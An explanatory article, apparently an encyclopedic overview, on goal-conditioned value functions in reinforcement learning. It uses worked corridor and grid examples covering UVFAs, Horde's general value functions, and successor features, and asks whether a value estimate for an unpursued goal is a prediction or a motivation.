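# Goal-conditioned value functions: estimating the return of goals an agent does not pursue

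## Rewards, value functions and the question they raise

A goal-conditioned value function is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a situation and a goal and estimates how much reward an agent would collect by pursuing that goal. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. One such network can estimate the reward for a very large number of goals, although the agent pursues only one at a time. This makes these networks useful for studying whether a system with an internal estimate of future reward, as many trained systems have, wants that reward or only predicts it. That question belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend.

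The question is easier to state precisely once the ordinary, single-goal case is in place.

### Reward, return and value

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's main textbook. An agent interacts with its environment in discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes the environment at that moment, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns each action a probability in each state.

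Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a robot that collects empty cans. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when the hardware for it is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

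What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts about 39% as much as the same reward on the next step. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. At the same γ, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to a return of 10.

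The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Both are determined by the environment and the policy. The agent has only an estimate of them, held in a table or a neural network, and researchers use the name "value function" for both the true values and the estimate.

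The same chapter gives an example in which an agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and most other moves give 0. Any action in cell A, on the top row, gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom cell of the same column. The value of A under this random policy is 8.8, which is less than the immediate reward of 10 because the agent lands where it will probably soon hit the edge.

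The value of A depends on the random policy as well as on the grid. On the same grid, an agent that walked straight back up to A after every drop would collect 10 on every fifth step, and the value of A for that agent would be about 24.4. An estimate of return is always for a particular way of acting, which need not be how the agent is acting now.

Values at neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state must equal the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This is the Bellman equation:

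V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is an average over the actions the policy might pick and the ways the environment might respond. We can check this on the centre cell of the grid. Its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.75. No move from the centre brings any reward, so its value should be 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.7, which matches the value in the grid.

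### Learning by correcting an estimate

The environment gives an agent rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values repeatedly from experience. Sutton and Barto's opening chapter, *Introduction*, calls the central role of value estimation arguably the most important lesson of six decades of work on reinforcement learning.

One way to estimate a value is to wait until an episode ends, add up the rewards, and average over many episodes. The more common way turns the Bellman equation into a correction. Li (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the rule, known as temporal-difference learning:

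V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The target, r + γV(s′), is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The full expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the target minus the old estimate. The step size α sets what fraction of this error each update adds to the old estimate.

Suppose every estimate on the grid starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first time the agent acts in A, it receives a reward of 10, the target is 10, and its estimate for A rises to 1. The next time it steps onto A from the neighbouring corner, it receives no reward, but the target is now 0.9 × 1, so the estimate for the corner rises to 0.09. Value spreads backwards in this way from the places that give reward to the places that lead to them. The rule corrects each estimate partly by using another estimate, but Li notes that the estimates still converge under certain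 conditions.

Temporal-difference learning can give a state a value that differs from every return the agent has received from it. Sutton and Barto give an example with two states. The data contain one visit to the first state, which led to the second and ended with a total reward of 0. The second state's average return over all its visits is ¾. Averaging whole returns gives the first state a value of 0, which fits the data perfectly. Temporal-difference learning gives it ¾, because the first state has always led to the second. If the future depends only on the current state, Sutton and Barto expect the temporal-difference estimate to do better on new data. The estimate therefore behaves much like a forecast, since it depends on which states follow which as well as on past rewards.

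### From values to actions

An agent needs a rule that turns values into actions. The simplest is the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) in state s. An agent that is always greedy may never discover that another action is better, so a common variant takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

That creates an awkward situation. The agent would like values for the best way of acting, but it has to act somewhat badly in order to learn them. Off-policy learning gets round this by separating two policies. The agent learns about a target policy from experience that a different policy, the behaviour policy, produces. The main requirement is coverage: the behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action that the target policy would take. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989:

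Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target uses the next action with the highest current estimate, whether or not the agent takes it. The estimates therefore approach the values of the optimal policy whatever policy the agent follows, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows that an agent's value estimates can be correct for a policy other than the one it follows. The agent must cross a grid whose lower edge is a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent acts at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the correct values for a policy with no random actions, which takes the shortest route along the cliff edge. The agent follows that route, but its random actions sometimes make it fall. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent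 actually takes next in its update target, even when that action is random. It learns a longer, safer path and collects more reward during training.

Off-policy learning also lets an agent learn from recordings of a human expert or reuse experience from its own earlier policies. Another use Li lists is learning several policies from the experience of one, which makes it practical to estimate values for many goals at once.

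In an actor–critic agent, a critic estimates returns and an actor chooses the actions. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained simulated robot arms with an actor–critic method suited to continuous actions. The critic learns much as in Q-learning, except that its target uses the action the actor would choose next. The actor learns through small adjustments that raise the critic's estimate for the action the actor outputs.

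The actor and the critic need different learning rules. In the version Sutton and Barto describe, the critic's temporal-difference error trains both, but the actor's rule must also record which action the agent took so that it credits the right one. A rule without that record can learn to predict but not to control.

### Forecast or wanting?

In the earlier grid example, the agent's value estimate rises from 3.3 to 8.8 when it steps from the corner onto cell A, even though it receives no reward for the step. It would be natural to say that the agent expects a reward. If the agent also uses these values to choose its moves, it would be nearly as natural to say that it is drawn to A.

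Sutton and Barto's textbook supports both descriptions. In the first chapter, they call values "predictions of rewards" and, a few lines later, say that agents choose actions based on them. In a later chapter, they follow psychologists in describing motivation as "processes that influence the direction and strength, or vigor, of behavior". They place the reward signal at the base of an agent's motivation. If the agent selects actions by a value function, its more immediate motive is to move toward states of higher value, and they call value functions the main driving force behind the direction of its behaviour. The two descriptions are compatible because the first concerns how a value relates to future reward and the second how it relates to the agent's actions.

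Working definitions of "prediction" and "motivation" help distinguish these relations. A prediction is an estimate of returns that can be right or wrong. We can test for one by running the policy in question and comparing the estimate with the returns that follow. A motivation is a state that steers action toward an outcome, and the test is to change that state and see whether the agent's behaviour shifts toward a different outcome.

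Examples of steering without forecasting, and of forecasting without steering, are easy to find. A thermostat's setting steers a room toward a temperature without forecasting anything. Some actors store a numerical preference for each action, and these preferences steer the agent without estimating any return. A critic left running after training can keep making accurate estimates while the actor alone picks every action. Both senses are deliberately minimal, and neither involves pleasure or feeling. A reader may object that steering is too little to count as wanting, since even a thermostat does it. That objection needs an answer, but a better one is possible after the evidence has been presented.

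In an agent that has one fixed goal and acts greedily on its own values, the same number can be described as a forecast or a desire. Sutton and Barto discuss a rat in a branching maze with food of different worth in each end box. Suppose the rat relies on stored action values, which at the first junction are 4 for left and 3 for right, so it goes left. If an experimenter raised the stored value for right to 5 without touching the food, the rat would go right. Two observers could agree about every turn the rat makes, before and after the change, and still disagree about whether it acted on a false forecast or now wants the right-hand side more.

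Behaviour is an even weaker guide than this suggests, because an agent can seek reward without a value function. Sutton and Barto mention evolutionary methods, which try out many fixed policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, vary them and repeat. The resulting agent may head for the food as reliably as any other without needing to estimate a return.

Looking inside an actor–critic agent helps somewhat, because the critic estimates return and a separate part, the actor, chooses actions. But training shaped the actor's choices by pushing it toward whatever the critic estimated highly. The critic could therefore be described as a pure forecaster whose output the training procedure uses, or as something that steers the agent slowly, through learning. When an agent has only one goal, there is no estimate for another goal to compare with the critic's, which is partly why the dispute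 over whether such agents pursue reward has been hard to settle.

A network trained on many goals lets us compare its estimate for the goal an agent is pursuing with its estimates for other goals. In one of the tasks that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, a robot arm has to push a box to a target position on a table. The critic takes the target as an input, along with the state and the action, and the target stays fixed for the whole episode. While the arm pushes the box toward a target on the right, an observer can give the critic a target on the left and read off an estimate. That estimate can be right or wrong about returns in the same way as the one for the current target, and both come from the same weights and the same kind of training. If the estimate for the left-hand target has no influence on the arm, then it is a prediction of reward without the matching motivation, in a network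 where another estimate of the same kind does help to steer. Whether it has no influence needs checking, because the two estimates share their weights, and training that changes one can change the other.

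## What a goal-conditioned value function estimates

To judge whether the robot arm's critic is accurate for the left-hand target, we need to know which return the critic estimates. That return cannot be the one for this target in the current episode, because the arm is pushing the box away from the target.

### A reward and a stopping rule for each goal

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) gave the definition that most later work uses, along with the name universal value function approximator (UVFA) for a single network that covers many goals. Under this definition, each goal g has its own reward function and its own stopping rule. The reward for arriving in state s′ is r(s′, g). The stopping rule is a discount, γ(s′, g), which has its ordinary value in most states and drops to 0 in any state that completes the goal. A discount of 0 removes all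 later rewards, so the sum of rewards ends there.

The value of an action then satisfies a version of the Bellman equation with the goal in every term:

Q(s, a, g) = E[ r(s′, g) + γ(s′, g) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) ]

The value of a state, V(s, g), is the highest Q(s, a, g) over the actions a available in s. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a network trained to approximate these functions across all states and goals. The goal affects the reward, the stopping rule, and the maximum over next actions. Taking that maximum means assuming that the agent goes on to do whatever is best for g.

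In the simplest case, a goal is a state, and entering it gives a reward of 1 while everything else gives 0. Schaul and colleagues point out that V(s, g) is then roughly the discounted probability of reaching g "under a policy that tries to reach it". Because of the discount, the value depends on both how likely the agent is to arrive and how long it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean certain arrival in three moves or a 90% chance of arrival in two.

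### The goal scored and the goal pursued

In a simple example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3 and can move one cell left or right. Goal A is cell 1 and goal B is cell 5. Entering the commanded goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Both goals are two moves from cell 3. The first move gives a reward of 0 and the second gives a reward of 1, so V(3, A) = V(3, B) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For goal B, moving right first gives Q(3, right, B) = 0.9. Moving left first puts the agent in cell 2, three moves from B, so the reward arrives on the fourth move and Q(3, left, B) = 0.9³ = 0.729.

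Now suppose the operator commands A. The agent walks left, enters cell 1 and stops. It never reaches cell 5, so its return on B is 0. The network's estimate of 0.9 for B was still correct, because that is the return the agent would get if it pursued B.

The notation V(s, g) hides this because it has room for only one goal. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a fuller notation in which the reward and the policy can each have a different goal. A simplified version is V(s, g | h), the expected return on goal g, starting from state s, when the agent pursues goal h. From cell 3, the corridor has four such values:

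| | Agent pursues A | Agent pursues B |
|---|---|---|
| Return on A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Return on B | 0 | 0.9 |

A UVFA estimates returns only when the two goals are the same, so V(s, g) is short for V(s, g | g). It gives 0.9 for both A and B, and no input makes it output either of the zeros.

Schroecker and Isbell also consider models of a single fixed policy, which estimate how well that policy would score on each goal if that goal were the task. The policy need not pursue any goal. For example, an agent that starts in cell 3, moves left or right at random, and stops at whichever end it reaches has an expected return on B of about 0.38. In slides on the UVFA work, Schaul illustrates the same distinction with a robot that could forecast whether it will hit a wall if it aims for the nearest wall, or if it heads for the door.

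The actual return can also differ, since an operator may change the command partway. If the agent takes one step left toward A and the operator then switches the goal to B, the agent reaches cell 5 on its fourth move. Its return on B, counted from the start, is 0.729. This equals Q(3, left, B), the return on B from moving left once and then pursuing B.

The return on B after leaving cell 3 could therefore be 0, 0.729 or 0.9, depending on what the agent pursues and when. None of these outcomes makes the original estimate of 0.9 wrong. To test the estimate, we would have to put the agent in cell 3 and command B without changing the command afterwards. If the agent then needed three moves, for example because of an obstacle, the estimate would be too high.

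The goal being scored also determines when the sum stops. When the agent reaches cell 1, the sum for A ends, but V(1, B) is still 0.729, the return available to an agent that heads for cell 5 from there. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) relies on this separation in training. When the agent achieves its commanded goal, the method marks an ending for that goal, draws a new goal and lets the agent continue from its current state.

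### Kaelbling's distances

The idea is much older than the name UVFA. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented DG-learning, a method for agents whose goals change while they are learning. The companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes the typical case as a delivery robot that receives one errand after another.

DG-learning has no reward function. It stores a table of distances, DG(s, a, g), where each entry estimates the number of steps to goal g if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best route. The distance is 0 when the agent is already at the goal. Otherwise, after each move, the method shifts the old entry part of the way toward a new target:

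1 + minₐ′ DG(s′, a′, g)

In the corridor, DG(3, right, B) is 2 and DG(3, left, B) is 4. When moves are deterministic, these distances contain the same information as the discounted values. A distance of n steps corresponds to a value of 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which gives 0.9 and 0.729 again. Like the discounted value, each distance assumes the agent takes the best route to g, so it describes what would happen if the agent pursued g.

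Kaelbling noticed that the update depends on the goal only "for bookkeeping purposes". A move from cell 3 to cell 2 is the same event whether the agent was heading for cell 1 or went the wrong way while heading for cell 5. She therefore had the method update the distance to every possible goal after every move. This all-goals update does not speed up learning about the current goal, but it prepares the agent for later ones. Kaelbling reported that the method needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning when the goals changed.

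Kaelbling conjectured that the method's estimates would converge but had no proof. The computation per move grew in proportion to the number of states. The method also needed a separate table entry for every combination of state, action and goal, so it could not estimate the distance to a goal outside the table.

### Horde and its question functions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended value functions well beyond reaching places. They wanted a robot to hold a large stock of knowledge about its own experience, all of it in the form of estimated returns. Their general value function takes four inputs besides the state and action, which they call question functions because together they specify what the number is about:

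- the policy π that the agent is assumed to follow;
- the termination function γ, which gives the chance of continuing on arrival in each state;
- the reward r, added up at every step;
- the terminal reward z, received in the state where the sum stops.

The functions can estimate quantities that have little to do with reward in the usual sense. In a board game, setting r to 1 and z to 0 makes the return equal the number of moves left. Sutton and colleagues also imagine a racer's spouse, who cares less about when the race ends than about when the racer gets home for dinner. The spouse's forecast would stop when the racer gets home, which is not a stopping point in the race itself.

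Goal B in the corridor fits this form. Let π be the policy that heads for cell 5, r be 0 everywhere, and z be 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. Let γ be 0 in cell 5 and 0.9 in the other cells. The discount is now a 10% chance that the episode ends with nothing each time the agent arrives in a cell other than 5. The value from cell 3 is still 0.9. If we replace π with the policy that heads for cell 1 and keep the other three functions, we get the return on B while pursuing A, which is 0. A general value function can therefore represent every entry in the corridor table.

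Horde consists of many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons. Each has its own question functions and estimate, and all learn in parallel from whatever the robot does. A prediction demon estimates the return of a given policy. A control demon's policy is to take the action with the highest value under its own estimate, so it learns how to achieve something. A UVFA estimate resembles a control demon's, since both are for a policy that pursues the goal being evaluated. A prediction demon can also use a control demon's policy, for example to estimate whether the light sensor will read high if the robot follows a wall for as long as it can.

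Sutton and colleagues tested the design on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, magnetism and nearby obstacles. One demon predicted the number of time steps before the robot would hit an obstacle if it kept driving forward. During learning, the robot repeatedly drove forward, reversed and rested. When it drove at a wall, the predictions closely matched the time remaining. Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. It learned the correct time on carpet, and adjusted after the researchers suspended the robot in the air and again after they put it on a wooden floor.

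The control demons are closer to the case of unpursued goals. In one experiment, the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 time steps, a little under three hours. Meanwhile, eight control demons each learned how to maximise a different sensor reading. From time to time, the researchers paused learning, gave one demon control of the robot for 250 steps and measured the reward it collected. All eight ended up near the best possible performance. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight that way, one after another, would have taken about 200,000.

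In the last experiment, one control demon learned from 61,200 steps of random driving to seek light. The researchers then placed the robot in the middle of its pen, facing away from a lamp, and let the demon control it. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light.

These results are good evidence that a system can learn how to pursue a goal from behaviour that does not serve it. They are weaker evidence that the system's value estimates are accurate. Sutton and colleagues compared the prediction demons' estimates with measured returns, but for the control demons they measured only how well the robot performed. A demon can choose well with inaccurate values as long as it ranks the actions correctly. Sutton and colleagues also make only suggestive comments about how a robot might use such a collection of estimates, which they call an important limitation.

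### Is an accurate estimate knowledge?

Sutton and colleagues treat an estimated value function as knowledge, and count it as accurate to the extent that it matches the true value function. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, object that accuracy is not enough for knowledge. Philosophers do not usually count a lucky guess as knowledge, even when it is true, because the guesser has no good grounds for it. Similarly, a value function that produced random numbers would occasionally match the return exactly. Checking it over more steps would show that the match was luck, but this requires choosing which states to check, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world makes one set of states a better choice than another.

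Their main example uses recordings of a person operating a robotic arm. They trained two value functions, which differed only in their input features, to predict the elbow angle over roughly the next two and a half seconds. The first function's predictions rose and fell before the elbow angle did. The second's followed the current angle, yet had the lower error. Judged by accuracy alone, the second function would count as better knowledge, even though it did not really anticipate the movement.

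Horde partly answers this objection by comparing an estimate with the expected return over a whole distribution of states and actions, so one lucky match counts for little. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012), by three of the Horde researchers, later tested such estimates at scale. A robot learned 795 predictions about five simple policies while acting mostly at random. Every few seconds, on average, it switched to following one of the five policies, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual results. By the end, the predictions accounted for a substantial part of the variation in returns.

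Such tests took up half of the robot's 7.3 hours, so White and colleagues developed a measure that needs no test runs. It is based on the difference between each estimate and the next reward plus the next estimate, counting only the part of the difference that the robot's features can represent. In a trial on 265 predictions, this measure changed over time in a similar way to the error from real tests. They then used it to track learning for 1,000 randomly generated policies without test runs of any of them.

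This answers the worry about lucky guesses better than the worry about which states to check. The measure gives most weight to states the robot visits often, and the policy in question might lead to other states. It also does not explain why the estimate that merely followed the elbow should count for less. A defender of Horde could accept that this estimate was the more accurate of the two on those recordings and say that usefulness is a separate matter, but that concedes much of what Kearney and Pilarski wanted to show.

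This objection matters less to the question of prediction and wanting. A prediction, in the sense given earlier, only has to be right or wrong about returns, and an estimate can be either without being grounded well enough to count as knowledge. The objection still matters in practice, because estimates that are accurate in the states an agent visits while pursuing A may be inaccurate along the route to B.

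### Four grades of "never pursued"

An unpursued goal is any goal other than the one the agent was commanded to pursue, but the basis for estimating its return varies greatly with the goal's history.

In the mildest case, the agent has pursued the goal before but is not pursuing it now. If an agent has walked to both ends of the corridor many times, its estimate for B is based on direct experience, even while it walks to A. This is usual in goal-conditioned training, where the commanded goal changes between episodes.

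A system may also learn to estimate the value of a goal from other experience, before it is ever commanded to pursue that goal. This was true of the Critterbot's eight sensor goals until the researchers first handed over control. Matthews and colleagues describe a similar case in a game, where an agent may achieve a hard goal by accident while pursuing another and form a rough estimate of its value. In their main experiments, the agent can be commanded to pursue only goals it has already come across at least once.

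Other goals play no part in training, either as commands or in updates. The network can estimate their values only by generalising from similar goals. Kaelbling's table could not do this, and UVFAs were built mainly to make it possible. For example, a corridor network trained only on cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 as goals would have to generalise to estimate the value for cell 3. A correct value exists for cell 3, as for any other goal, but no experience has directly corrected the network's estimate.

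Finally, a goal may be unreachable. If a cell 6 lies behind a solid wall, no policy reaches it, so its correct value is 0. A network that gives it 0.6 because it is next to cell 5 is wrong. In Kaelbling's version, the correct distance is infinite. If her table starts with every distance at 0, an unreachable goal first appears to be no steps away, and its estimated distance then grows with every update.

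Whether a goal is reachable depends on the environment, while the other cases depend on what happened in training, so an unreachable goal can also fit one of the other cases. For example, an operator could command cell 6 a thousand times, and the agent still couldn't reach it. A goal can also be reachable from some states but not others, as when a door locks behind the agent. The goal must be reachable for a correct estimate to describe a success the agent is passing up.

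### Goals that exclude one another

Goals that an agent cannot satisfy at the same time are a useful test of the definition. Matthews and colleagues built a set of 512 goals for Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. An agent can satisfy several of these goals at once, such as having a stone pickaxe and standing beside a furnace, but it cannot have exactly 4 and exactly 5 pieces of wood at the same time.

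Suppose an agent holds 3 pieces and stands next to a tree, where each action can add one piece. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount is again 0.9. The goal of holding 4 pieces is one action away, so its value is 1. The goal of holding 5 is two actions away, so its value is 0.9. Both estimates are correct, even though the agent can't hold exactly 4 and exactly 5 pieces at the same time.

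Unlike in the corridor, an agent here can collect the rewards for both goals in one episode, even though the goals cannot both be met at the same moment. An agent pursuing 5 pieces must first hold 4, so it collects the full reward for that goal on the way. An agent pursuing 4 pieces stops there and gets a return of 0 for the 5-piece goal.

The conflict becomes stricter if reaching a goal doesn't end the sum of rewards and the agent receives 0.1 for a goal on every step that ends with that goal's number of pieces. An agent that goes to 4 and stays there gets a return of 1 on that goal and 0 on the other. An agent that goes on to 5 and stays there gets 0.1 on the first goal, for its one step with 4 pieces, and 0.9 on the second. In both cases, the two returns add up to 1.

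Schroecker and Isbell show that, with rewards scaled in this way, a fixed policy's values form a probability distribution over the goals it will achieve. An agent always holds exactly one number of pieces, so its returns across all possible numbers must add up to 1, whatever policy it follows. Yet a correct UVFA would give a value of 1 for holding 4 pieces and 0.9 for holding 5, a total of 1.9, which no single policy could produce. The two values would contradict each other as forecasts of what the agent will do, but both can be correct because each assumes the agent is pursuing a different goal.

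## How one network generalises to goals it was not trained on

A UVFA's accuracy on a goal it was not trained on depends on how much carries over from other goals. Schaul and colleagues built UVFAs on the observation that goals resemble one another much as states do. For example, two neighbouring target positions have similar values from almost every starting point. Later methods rely less on this resemblance. They learn to predict what will happen under a policy, then calculate the reward it would bring.

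### Joined and two-stream networks

The most direct design joins the descriptions of the state and the goal into one input for an ordinary network, which outputs a value. Schaul and colleagues mostly used a two-stream design instead. One network, φ, converts the state into an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. A second network, ψ, converts the goal into an embedding of the same length. A simple function then combines the two, usually the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results:

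V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

The model combines the state and the goal only in this last step, so each state's embedding has to work for every goal. When the goals are themselves states, the two networks can also share their first layers. What they learn about a state as a starting point then also helps when that state is the goal.

Either design can learn directly, through small adjustments that reduce the error in V. Schaul and colleagues also devised a two-stage method for the two-stream design. In the first stage, they put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, leaving unknown entries blank. They then look for one embedding per row and one per column whose dot products reproduce the known entries. This is a low-rank factorisation, where the rank is the length of the embeddings. In the second stage, ordinary regression trains φ to map a description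 of each state to its row's embedding, and ψ to map a description of each goal to its column's embedding.

### Why a goal with no data can get a sensible estimate

A corridor with six cells shows what each stage contributes. As before, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can start in cell 1, 2 or 3, the training goals are cells 4 and 6, and one value is missing:

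| | Goal: cell 4 | Goal: cell 6 |
|---|---|---|
| From cell 1 | 0.81 | ? |
| From cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| From cell 3 | 1 | 0.81 |

Every route from these cells to cell 6 passes through cell 4, so the second column is 0.81 times the first, and one number is enough for each embedding. The three states get 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the two goals get 1 and 0.81. The missing entry is then 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.656, the correct value for a goal five moves away.

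Cell 5 is harder because it has no column, so the factorisation gives it no embedding. But the goal network has learned to output 1 for cell 4 and 0.81 for cell 6. If its output changes smoothly between them, it will give about 0.905 for cell 5. The estimated value of cell 5 is then 0.905 from cell 3 (the correct value is 0.9) and 0.733 from cell 1 (the correct value is 0.729).

These estimates are close because the state embeddings were already right, and only one number about the new goal had to be interpolated. The interpolation assumes that cells with similar coordinates have similar values, but two cells on opposite sides of a wall may have very different values.

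### Tests that supplied the correct values

In their first set of experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave the network correct values for some combinations of state and goal and tested it on others. This let them study generalisation separately from learning values through experience. They measured the error in the estimates and the policy quality, which is the return an agent collects when it uses those estimates to choose actions, scaled from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour.

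The first experiments used tables instead of networks for φ and ψ. As the embeddings got longer, policy quality soon reached the optimal level, while the error in the values kept falling. Good performance therefore did not prove that the values were accurate, as was also the case with Horde's control demons.

The next test used Lava World, a grid in which touching lava is deadly. Schaul and colleagues represented states and goals as grids of pixels. They trained a two-stream network on a random half of the goals in a single seven-by-seven room and tested it on the other half. The network estimated values for the unseen goals well enough to help choose actions. Because the split was random, the training goals covered every part of the room, and most unseen goals probably had neighbours in the training set, as cell 5 did.

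A harder test used a grid with four rooms. The training goals were in three of the rooms, and the test goals were in the fourth. The fourth room's cells had appeared in training as states, and the shared layers let the network use some of what it had learned about them when they became goals. Policy quality on the test goals was 24%, plus or minus 8, which is clearly better than random but far from optimal. Schaul and colleagues describe the resulting policy as likely to reach the test goals, so it presumably often reached them late or failed from some starting points.

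Even a mediocre estimate can be a useful starting point for further training. In a three-room Lava World, a network already trained on other goals needed about 1,000 samples to perform well on the test goals, compared with about 100,000 for a network trained from scratch.

### Tests that did not

An agent in a real task has no table of correct values, so Schaul and colleagues also tried learning from experience alone. They used a Horde of 12 demons to learn the values of 12 goals in Lava World, filled the table with the demons' estimates, and trained a UVFA on it with the two-stage method. The UVFA's mean squared error was 0.4 on 25 goals that had no demon, lower than the 0.6 on the 12 training goals. Errors that large would be very poor on the 0-to-1 scale of the values, so the figures may be on some other scale. The lower error on unseen goals suggests that generalising to them was not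 the main source of error.

Schaul and colleagues then moved to the video game Ms Pacman, treating each pellet on the screen as a goal and describing it by its coordinates. They trained a Horde of 150 demons directly on the screen images but used only 29 of them to train a UVFA. For five pellets outside the 29, they compared maps of the UVFA's values with maps of the values the Horde had learned. The maps looked similar, which shows that the UVFA could approximate what separate learners would have estimated. However, the Horde's values were themselves estimates, and the comparison did not include game scores. The researchers mention only preliminary, unquantified evidence that the resulting policies were decent.

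In the last experiment, the network learned without a Horde, updating its own estimates by Q-learning with a randomly chosen goal for each recorded move. Because this tended to be unstable, the researchers replaced the dot product with a function of the distance between the two embeddings, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. In a two-room Lava World, the network generalised well as long as it trained on about a quarter of the possible state–goal pairs, although it never reached optimal behaviour. The test held out pairs rather than whole goals, so the network could have trained on the same goal from other states. The test is therefore closer to filling in the missing entry for cell 6 than to estimating a value for cell 5.

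### Successor features

A UVFA's estimate for a new goal depends on how closely the goal resembles those it was trained on. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that avoids this dependence for some goals. The method describes each step by a set of features, such as whether the agent has just picked up a can. A goal is a list of weights, w, that gives the reward for each feature. An action's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy.

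Suppose an agent in a corridor has a can two cells to its left and a bottle one cell to its right. Its policy is to go to the nearest remaining item until it has both. If it moves left first, it reaches the can on move 2 and the bottle on move 5. If it moves right first, it reaches the bottle on move 1 and the can on move 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the successor features are:

| First move | Cans | Bottles |
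|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| Right | 0.729 | 1 |

The value of an action for any goal is now a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = (successor features of a in s) · w

If a can is worth 1 and a bottle 2, moving left is worth 0.9 + 2 × 0.656 = 2.21 and moving right is worth 0.729 + 2 × 1 = 2.73. If the operator then decides that bottles are worth −1, the values become 0.24 for left and −0.27 for right. The agent needs no new experience to compute the new values, even if the new goal doesn't resemble an earlier one.

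The value of 0.24 is correct for an agent that picks up both items. An agent that pursued the new goal properly would take the can, leave the bottle and get a return of 0.9. Successor features for one policy therefore give the return that policy would get on a new goal, which is the kind of value a UVFA cannot represent. Barreto and colleagues get better behaviour by comparing the successor features of several policies to choose actions.

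Successor features can be learned with standard temporal-difference learning, because they obey a Bellman equation in which each feature takes the place of the reward. If the weights are unknown, ordinary regression can estimate them from observed rewards. Barreto and colleagues compare the weights to an animal's taste for food and water, which changes as it becomes hungry or thirsty. The animal can use the same forecast of what will happen to make different choices as its tastes change.

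The reward must be a weighted sum of the features. An agent with features for cans and bottles can't represent a goal about cups, and an agent that must reach arbitrary cells needs a feature for each cell.

### Separating the goal from the policy

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, combined the two approaches. Their network has separate inputs for the goal being scored and the goal being pursued. The vector w describes the reward, and a second vector, z, identifies a policy by the reward for which that policy is best:

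Q(s, a, w, z) = (successor features of a in s under policy z) · w

Setting z equal to w gives the ordinary UVFA estimate. The correction to the successor features depends on z but not on w, so one recorded step can improve the estimates for policy z on every goal.

Borsa and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a traveller in a new city. She already knows where to find the best coffee and the best food, but finding places that serve both well takes some research, which carries a small penalty. If training covers only two goals, all coffee and all food, research is never worthwhile, so the successor features of the two resulting policies contain no useful information about the places that serve both. A traveller who wants both equally gets a reward of about 0.71 by following either policy, but could get 1, minus the research penalty, from a place that serves both well. Borsa and colleagues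 also trained their network on policies for randomly drawn mixtures of the two preferences. It quickly came close to optimal behaviour on about 50 test preferences and outperformed an ordinary UVFA.

The researchers also tested the method in a three-dimensional room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each of the four training goals rewarded collecting one type of object. The test goals combined the types, and some gave a negative reward for certain objects, which no training goal had done. Every network did fairly well without further learning, even the ordinary UVFAs, but the ones with successor features did considerably better. When the researchers trained on policies from a wider range around the four training goals, the version with z equal to w improved a good deal more. The training goals had not changed, so the gain came from learning about policies that the agent had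 not been told to follow.

### Forward-backward representations

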